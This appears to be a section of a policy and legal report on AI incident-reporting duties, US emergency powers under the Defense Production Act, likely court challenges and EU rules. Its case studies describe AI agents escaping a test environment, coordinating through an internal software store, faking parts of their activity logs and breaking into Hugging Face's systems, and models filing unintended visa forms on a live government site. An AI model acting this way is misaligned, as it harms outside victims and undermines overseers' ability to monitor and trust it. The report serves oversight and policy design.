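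The FTC can also act against deceptive statements to consumers. A developer that advertised its compliance with the September accord but never hired an auditor might be liable for deception, even though the accord is voluntary. The FTC could not use the same theory to require a report within 24 hours, because none of the accord's four layers promises one.

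## Writing an incident-reporting order that works

Whichever law the government relies on, a badly drafted reporting duty can miss the events that matter most. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's law on frontier AI had been in force for six months, but Jonathan Snow, of the governor's emergency office, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

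To draft a temporary reporting rule under section 705 of the DPA, the Department of Commerce would have to decide who reports and to whom, which events count, whether to include near-misses, and what happens after a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists these among the main choices.

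### What three states require

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White note. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules. Illinois also chose 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

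| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Probably January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Main triggers | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Key definitions now closer to California's | Much the same list as California's |
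| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |

It is unclear when Illinois's incident-reporting requirement takes effect because law firms' summaries differ. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect in January 2027, and those on safety frameworks and audits later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 in a sentence that also lists incident reporting.

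Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers have filed any reports in California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office must publish anonymized summaries every year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### Who must report

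SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer can tell whether it meets this threshold, but outsiders often cannot. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law in January 2026.

Commerce could instead name the companies in the order. That would leave no doubt about who must comply, but it would miss any developer that officials have not heard of. A safer order would use the compute threshold and also let Commerce add a company by written notice.

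The order should cover models in training, testing and internal use as well as released ones. A rule limited to public products would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What triggers a report

A trigger based on harm produces few reports, and a company can usually tell whether it applies. SB 53 mostly takes this approach. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal a model and the developer would owe California no report until someone was hurt. SB 53 defines "catastrophic" harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

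New York's legislature first tried a reporting trigger based on risk. Its 2025 bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. That could include events that had not yet hurt anyone, which gives earlier warning but requires staff to estimate risk during an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns about terms like "critical safety incident", noting that the federal cyber-reporting law still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

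*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and someone then used it to attack an electricity substation, the developer would have to report the attack.

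This definition includes near-misses and leaves less to argue about during an incident. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but such broad claims would bring back much of the vagueness the proposal is meant to remove. The proposal also covers only released models, although Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use. The proposal would suit a permanent law better than an emergency order, because developers would need time to write the cases.

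For an emergency, a list of concrete events is the better choice. Nuclear regulators use one. For example, a plant must report when its emergency cooling system starts, whether or not anyone was in danger. Ortega cites a plant that reported in 2024 that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, though nothing suggested a meltdown. The October federal guidance comes close with its definition of a "control incident", but that definition depends on whether an agent's actions were "significant". An order should instead require a report when an agent enters another organization's system.

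A long list creates its own problem. Suppose six developers each find ten minor boundary crossings a day, and an official needs two hours to assess each one. That makes

6 × 10 × 2 = 120 hours of work a day,

or 15 people doing nothing else. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026) also urges the state to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. A drafter can do both by asking for serious events within a day and minor ones in a monthly list.

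### When the clock starts

An order needs to specify what starts the reporting deadline. SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. Illinois's deadline runs from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. That wording is better for an emergency because the deadline can start before anyone establishes the cause.

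The order should also specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. If only executives' knowledge counts, the company gains time whenever engineers fail to pass on bad news. If any employee's knowledge counts, the company could miss the deadline because a junior researcher misread a log. A reasonable compromise is to count the knowledge of anyone whose job includes security, safety, or running and monitoring the model, and to require the company to give those people a way to raise an alarm at any hour.

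### What to report, and to whom

California and New York at first ask only for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. (IRMI quotes the New York list.) An official trying to contain an incident also needs to know whether the agents are still running, which outside systems they entered, what the company has done about it, and whom to call. All of this fits on a page, and the company should be free to write "unknown" where it doesn't have an answer.

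The order should require developers to update their first report. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its first report but does not have to. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that a second affected company emerged a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The final report should trace the incident back to the first warning sign and identify who saw it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI agents' behavior, but Mission Local notes that their review covered only June 26 to July 13 and, by agreement, left out how effective the company's safeguards were.

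Under section 705, reports would naturally go to Commerce, which can share them with the agencies that protect networks. Victims should be able to report too. California's portal accepts reports from both the public and developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

From January a developer could owe reports on the same event to California, New York, Illinois and Commerce, and perhaps to the Pentagon under a contract. SB 53 lets California's emergency office reduce this duplication by designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal standards then also complies with SB 53's reporting rules. A temporary federal rule could qualify if it covered everything on California's list, but a subpoena to one company probably could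 not. New York and Illinois would have to agree separately to accept copies of the federal report.

### Protecting secrets and limiting liability

An early report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, so a leak could help other attackers. The first report should name the affected product but leave out working attack code, which the company can hand over later through a secure channel. Section 705 already protects information when the company asks for confidential treatment.

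Some of what officials learn should still reach other developers, who may be running similar agents. California plans to anonymize its annual summaries, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may easily guess which one had the incident. A prompt technical warning with the company's name removed would help other developers more than an annual count of incidents.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly, though SB 53 did not require it to. California's attorney general then opened an investigation, and in November he sued the company over its agents' attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company that kept quiet about a similar event would have avoided the investigation and the lawsuit for as long as nobody found out.

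Full immunity would encourage reports but would also protect a reckless developer from the consequences of its conduct. With no protection, companies would have lawyers review every sentence of a report before sending it. As a compromise, the federal cyber-reporting law generally bars regulators from basing a penalty on the report itself. Commerce could make a similar promise about its own use of reports and withdraw it from companies that report late or lie. An investigator could still prove the same facts from other evidence.

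Such a promise would not bind California's attorney general or a victim that sued. Section 707 of the DPA might protect the act of reporting, but it would not cover the break-in.

Fines also give companies a reason to report. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, according to Wilson Sonsini, while section 705 allows a fine of up to $10,000. But neither fine would be decisive for a company worried about a much larger lawsuit.

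### What the government does next

SB 53 obliges the emergency office to review developers' reports but gives it no power to order a repair. Ortega's proposal goes much further, in three steps:

1. The agency coordinates containment, for instance by bringing together power companies and other agencies after an attack on the grid.
2. Once the danger has passed, it investigates the cause, with access to the developer's documents and to the model itself.
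3. It can then require every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident, to strengthen its security.

Commerce could do much of the investigating under section 705, though its access to the model might be disputed. It could not use that section to order repairs. Even agencies that can both investigate and order repairs can be slow to act. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, regulators did not issue new federal fire rules until 1980.

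California's November recommendations, which are not yet law, would add a power to shut down an AI model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and investigate afterwards. The recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

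Incident reports will not always reveal how serious a danger is. Wasil and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which a new model sometimes tries to hack its data center. The attempts seem unmotivated, and evaluators doubt they could tell if the model were planning to deceive them. For such cases, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government regularly interview developers' employees and that auditors be stationed inside the companies. Nuclear regulators similarly placed at least two inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An emergency unit inside government would track dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials. It could also read incident reports as they arrive, when there might otherwise be no one trained to do so.

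### A draft order

A workable order for the running example could be short:

1. It applies to companies above the 10^26 threshold and to any that Commerce notifies, and to all their models, released or not.
2. A company reports within 24 hours if an agent escapes the environment meant to confine it, or enters an outside system without permission.
3. It also reports within 24 hours if someone steals or alters model weights, if a user gets substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, or if a model causes death, serious injury or major damage.
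4. The clock starts when responsible staff know facts that support a reasonable belief. Related events count as one incident.
5. The company updates its report after 72 hours and then weekly, files a final account within 60 days, and preserves all logs.
6. Failed escapes and other minor crossings go into a monthly list.
7. Commerce keeps reports confidential, does not use a timely and honest report as the basis for a penalty, and staffs a telephone line day and night.
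8. The order lapses after 90 days unless Commerce renews it with reasons.

The order should also state its link to the DPA, such as a pending decision on whether to buy defensive computing.

### Testing it on Hugging Face

OpenAI's accounts of a real incident offer a test of these choices. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned down. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents stuck on difficult tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They used an internal software store as a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between July 10 and July 13.

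Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The table shows when a 24-hour report would have been due if the 24 hours had started at each point. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production machines on July 11.

| What OpenAI staff knew | Clock starts | Report due | Compared with July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees forbidden internet access and message-board activity | About May 26 | About May 27 | More than six weeks before |
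| Security staff trace suspicious network activity to the test | June 27 | June 28 | 13 days before |
| Responders find that agents' activity has compromised the software store at administrator level | July 5 | July 6 | 5 days before |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 | 10 days after |

Under the draft, the reporting period starts in late May, because by then an agent had escaped its environment and a team had seen it. If the order counted only what leaders knew about harm to an outside company, the report would have been due on July 21, the day OpenAI told the public anyway.

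An early report might not have prevented the attack. On June 27 the on-call staff decided the test could continue, and an official reading a one-page summary might have agreed. But a report after July 5 would have given the government a reason to ask, before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, whether the agents still had a way out.

Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face's July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says it detected the attack with the help of AI and reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's evidence included the internet name of OpenAI's software store, so an office holding reports from both companies might have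 made the connection sooner.

SB 53 did not clearly exclude the incident. The law exempts safety evaluations only in its category for models that deceive their developer, and only if the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law exempts evaluations of this sort, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Mission Local reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so the state could have argued that the deception category applied, though it would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

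The federal order also has a weak point, because Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Commerce would have to argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could go on to break into a power company.

### Testing it on the visa forms

Anthropic's incident was much smaller. During testing, its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. This falls well short of SB 53's thresholds, but the federal task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure of incidents.

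The draft order might miss it as well. A public website is open for people to submit forms, so the models arguably entered nothing without permission. The October guidance's test is whether an agent's actions were "uninstructed", and that may not cover the incident either. If testers told a model to complete an application and wrongly believed the site was a copy, the model was following its instructions. To cover such cases, the drafter could require companies to report any submission they did not intend to make to a government system. These events should be rare enough to report within 24 hours, and officials need to know which of their records are false.

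The reporting period would start when someone at Anthropic realized the site was live. Visa officials would see 20 unfinished forms and have little reason to suspect an AI model, so the evidence would probably be in Anthropic's logs. Section 705 lets Commerce order a company to keep those logs but gives it little basis for ordering anyone to read them. But Commerce can use the monthly list to ask what share of agent runs the company reviews, and how soon. A developer that reviews very few would have to say so, so officials would know not to take its short list of incidents as a sign of safety.

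## How the courts would test an emergency order

A developer that objects to an emergency order would normally sue in federal district court and ask the judge to suspend the order while the case continues. The judge would first look for a statute that authorizes the order, because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them.

In the running example, suppose the government has sent three documents. A section 705 subpoena gives the developer 24 hours to report what its agents did. A rated order reserves 20,000 of the cloud provider's chips for 30 days. A directive under Title I suspends the training run until the developer shows that the new model is safe.

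### Statutory authority

Judges would interpret the DPA themselves, because the Supreme Court told courts in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. They must still respect discretion that Congress expressly granted, and the DPA gives the president broad discretion.

The developer would then raise the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Six justices held that those words did not let the agency force a nationwide shift away from coal, because a decision of that size needed clear authorization from Congress. The Court considers the scale of the action and whether the government has used the statute that way before.

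The government's best reply is that these orders involve far less money than the $430 billion student loan cancellation that the Court blocked in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). At $3 per chip-hour, the rated order is worth $43.2 million, and 14 days of idle chips would cost the developer about $101 million. The developer would answer that the same power would let the government stop every run in the country. In the tariff case, the justices who applied the doctrine considered how broad a power the president claimed, as well as the tariffs he had imposed.

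Courts probably would not exempt the order because of an emergency. The three justices who refused an emergency exception in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling pointed out that a six-justice majority had rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*. Arnold & Porter (2026) advises litigators to use this point against other crisis powers, including those for public health and national security, but notes that wartime could be different.

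National security is a better argument for the government. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito joined the majority in *West Virginia*, but in the tariff case they would have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress often means to give presidents flexibility in foreign affairs and national security. The government would therefore stress that the DPA is a defense statute and that the agents had entered critical networks, while the developer would stress that the case concerns an American company, American data centers and no known foreign actor.

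Lawyers disagree about how much the major questions doctrine still matters. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin writes that it may prove less important than it seemed. Justice Barrett now describes it as ordinary statutory interpretation, and Levin sees no sign that Chief Justice Roberts would have ruled differently on the tariffs without it. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), expect it to matter a great deal, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for training or releasing models.

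The subpoena and the rated order would do well under either view, because the DPA expressly mentions requiring reports and requiring companies to accept contracts. The directive relies on the word "allocate", which does not clearly cover stopping a run so that nobody uses the chips.

### Reasons and emergency findings

Even an official with clear authority must act reasonably. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored important facts or failed to explain itself. The president is not an agency, so this test does not apply to his proclamation, but it does apply to Commerce's actions under the proclamation. The DPA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act covers the procedures for making rules and leaves judicial review in place.

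A 2024 case about cryptocurrency miners shows how quickly a weak emergency finding can fail. The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics arm, obtained emergency approval to make miners answer a monthly survey about their facilities. It argued that a rising Bitcoin price and a cold snap could together unsettle power markets. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), the miners replied that they are among the first customers to lose power in cold weather. A trade association and a mining company sued on February 22, the day before the first answers were due.

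The next day a judge suspended the survey for the two plaintiffs and the association's members. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) that the agency's facts probably fell "far short" of justifying emergency procedures. The agency had estimated that the form took 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The agency offered to delay enforcement for a month, but the judge thought the promise was too weak because it did not bind the other defendants. Within a week the government dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

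This was one trial judge's early view, and the settlement ended the case before any appeal. But the case concerned an urgent federal demand for data from large computing facilities, so a developer's lawyers would cite it. The government has much better facts in the running example, because the agents have already broken into networks. The government's finding should name the affected systems, explain what could happen in the next few days, and estimate honestly how long the report will take to write.

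The stated reason also has to be the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's explanation appeared contrived. If internal messages showed that officials had ordered the chips mainly to slow the training run, the rated order could be challenged on the same ground.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to compelled disclosures:

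- **Strict scrutiny** requires the narrowest means of serving a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the interest and the law.
- **The *Zauderer* test** requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate interest and no undue burden. It comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements and covers purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own services.

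In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded abortions. The notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to take positions on contested political questions.

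More recent rulings favor requirements to report facts. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information to the state. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the decision reserves strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. The drug makers' association PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

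In November 2026 the same appeals court divided California's climate disclosure laws along similar lines. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), companies must still report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But the state probably cannot make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or answer speculative questions about climate risk. Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reports. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains his view that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

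Most of the 24-hour report would fall on the safe side of that line, because which networks the agents entered, and when, are facts about the developer's own operations. Requiring the developer to say whether the incident makes a catastrophe more likely would be harder to defend, because that is a prediction. An order should therefore require the developer to report what the model did and leave that judgment to officials. The developer could borrow from Bennett and argue that a confidential report to Commerce informs no customer or investor. The government's best answer is *Stolfi*, because the court there applied the intermediate test to reports that companies send to a state agency.

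Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already tested these arguments by suing over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later, but not a likelihood, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the appeals court to give governments substantial leeway over such laws. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeals judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18.

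### Code as speech

The developer might also argue that the directive restricts its speech. Its best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people read and write. But it said judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

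Mark and Scher argue that these cases probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They reason that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, and that weights instruct a machine rather than inform a person. A critic could answer that a language model exists to produce language, so its functional parts are hard to separate from its expressive ones.

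A pause in training is further from a speech restriction than an order against publishing, because a training run communicates nothing to anyone while it is under way. The developer would reply that restricting the means of producing speech can also violate the First Amendment, citing the 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers use. But that tax singled out the press, whereas the pause would be based on what the agents did to other people's networks, not on the views expressed in the model's output. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

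An order against releasing the model would be harder to defend, since users want to read its output. Mark and Scher think a court would probably let the government require approval before release if it provided procedural safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, those include a short deadline for the government's decision and prompt review by a judge. An order forbidding engineers to publish their research would face the strongest objection. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

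### Searches and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also protects business records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court said a hotel must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it can be punished for refusing. It suggested that officers could use a simple subpoena, and could guard the register if they feared the hotel would tamper with it.

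Section 705 largely provides this review through its contempt procedure, but it also makes willful refusal a crime. The subpoena should therefore state that the government will not seek penalties for the period when a prompt court challenge is pending, if the developer preserves its logs.

Courts generally enforce an administrative subpoena if it is relevant to a lawful inquiry, reasonably specific and not too burdensome. A demand for a report on one known incident should easily meet that test. Routine demands on a whole industry are more likely to be blocked. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on nearly all their local hosts every month, because the city had not tied the demand to any particular suspicion.

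The government has two further arguments. Officials may search without prior review when delay would be dangerous, which could justify immediate access to a server that was still directing an attack. They also have more freedom to search businesses in "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* the Court noted that it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI is much less regulated than any of these.

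### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) is a clear example of a taking. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike. It made the managers its agents and had them put up signs reading "United States Property!" The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and awarded Pewee $2,241.26 for wage costs the company incurred during the government's control.

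The gold mine owners lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had only stopped them from mining gold and had never occupied or used their mines. The Court was reluctant to require payment for a temporary wartime restriction. A pause in training looks much more like this case than like Pewee's. A developer would have a somewhat better argument in peacetime, but in 2002 the Court held that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

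If the government took over the developer's data center and ran its own work there, it would have to pay compensation under *Pewee*. The rated order avoids most of this problem because the government pays the cloud provider the normal price. The developer, as the displaced customer, would probably get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable contract because the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output. The Court held that the government had not taken the contract, only made it impossible to perform.

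An order to hold chips ready without compensation would carry more legal risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them set aside part of their crop. The government could argue that unused computing capacity differs from a physical crop, but paying for the reserved capacity would be simpler.

Trade secrets can also be property, and in 1984 the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then discloses them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug makers' claim of this kind in *Stolfi*, but section 705's promise of confidentiality would give an AI developer a stronger claim.

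### How quickly a court can act

A developer must obey the order while its case is pending unless a judge suspends it. The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day, as in the crypto case. It usually lasts 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the government's consent. A preliminary injunction usually takes weeks to obtain and can last until the final judgment. To get either one, the developer must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that money cannot later repair, and that suspending the order is fair and in the public interest.

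The last requirement favors the government in a real emergency. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions because the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm. A judge who hears that agents are still inside a hospital network may be just as reluctant to block an emergency order.

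The rules on compensation also affect whether a court would grant an injunction. The cloud provider will be paid for its chips, so it can hardly claim irreparable harm. But the developer probably cannot recover the cost of a pause, and some courts, including the one in the crypto case, treat unrecoverable costs as irreparable harm. A judge could therefore suspend a pause more easily than a seizure, though the pause would cost the government less.

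A successful lawsuit might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court barred judges from issuing injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs full relief, though courts may still be able to set aside an agency's rule entirely.

An order that stands for only two weeks can still achieve a lot. The reserved chips would provide

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 6.72 million chip-hours,

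or nearly half of what the government ordered. Officials should schedule the most urgent defensive work first in case they lose the rest. The report would have done most of its work within days, because officials could already have warned the victims. A judge could make the government destroy its copy, but the victims would not have to undo their repairs. A 14-day pause would gain little unless someone used the time to test the partly trained model or improve the controls on it.

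### Ranking the three demands

| Demand | Still in force after two weeks? | Upheld in the end? | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour report | Very likely, and probably already answered | Likely | The short deadline, and any questions that ask for opinions |
| 20,000 chips for 30 days | Likely | Likely, by a smaller margin | Whether the government needs that many |
| Pause until the model is shown to be safe | Uncertain | Unlikely | No statute clearly authorizes it |

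The incident report ranks first because it burdens the developer least and concerns an incident that has already happened. A judge who thought 24 hours too short could allow 72 and leave the rest of the subpoena intact. If Commerce instead required every developer to report indefinitely, which the Institute for Law & AI calls unusual, that demand would probably rank below the chip order, because developers could also rely on the Airbnb ruling.

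The chip order relies on the priorities power, which Rozenshtein calls well established. It still ranks second because a challenger could dispute more facts, such as how many chips the work requires and whether the government could have rented them elsewhere. Those objections seem more likely to narrow the order than to defeat it.

A court would probably reject the pause because no statute authorizes it, without reaching the constitutional questions. The pause is also vulnerable because it has no end date. It lasts until the developer proves its model safe, and the directive sets no standard for doing so. The government's chances would improve if it limited the pause to 14 days, gave the chips to network defenders during that time, and produced evidence that the model in training was taking part in the intrusions. A judge might then leave the order in place until it expired, even while doubting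 that the DPA allowed it. The developer could still continue its lawsuit after the order expired, since courts can decide disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for normal review. If the government lost, it would have more difficulty ordering another pause.

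## Emergency powers outside the United States

American law gives the government no clear power to pause a training run. Emergency statutes in Britain and Canada probably give their governments that power, and Chinese officials would need little new authority. But most frontier developers are American and train their models in the United States, so these governments would often be trying to control a company outside their borders.

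Suppose the developer in the running example sells its model worldwide, and its agents have entered the network of a large hospital group in Europe, Britain or Canada. The training run continues in the United States, but the government where the hospitals are located wants the same report, the same 20,000 chips and the same pause.

### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer's new model would use a hundred times as many. A company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission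 could not enforce it until August 2026.

A code of practice gives companies two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer would have two days if the agents had shut down the hospitals' systems for good, but probably five if they had only copied files. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules.

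Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An amending law postponed many of the high-risk rules and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Until then, Article 73 will matter little in an emergency.

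The same amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will also receive serious-incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should spare the company from dealing with a different AI supervisor in each member state.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules began to apply on September 11, 2026, requires faster reporting. Manufacturers must give an early warning of a severe incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the rules cover foreign companies that sell in the EU, but generally not stand-alone cloud services. They might therefore apply to a coding agent that customers install on their own computers but not to the same model used through a website. The rules also concern the security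 of the product itself, so the developer could argue that they don't cover an attack by its agents on somebody else's network.

### What the Commission can order

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, compared with a $10,000 fine under the DPA.

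These powers concern a model's availability on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so it gives the Commission no clear power to pause a training run, even one in Europe. The exclusion could also weaken incident reporting, since OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

### Europe's crisis laws and compute

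The EU's Chips Act of 2023 has a crisis stage that resembles the DPA in some ways. Its text, on EUR-Lex, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission finds serious disruption in the chip supply, with shortages severe enough to harm critical sectors such as health or energy.
2. It consults a board of member states' representatives and proposes the crisis stage to the Council, where national ministers vote.
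3. The Council can activate the stage by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can prolong it.
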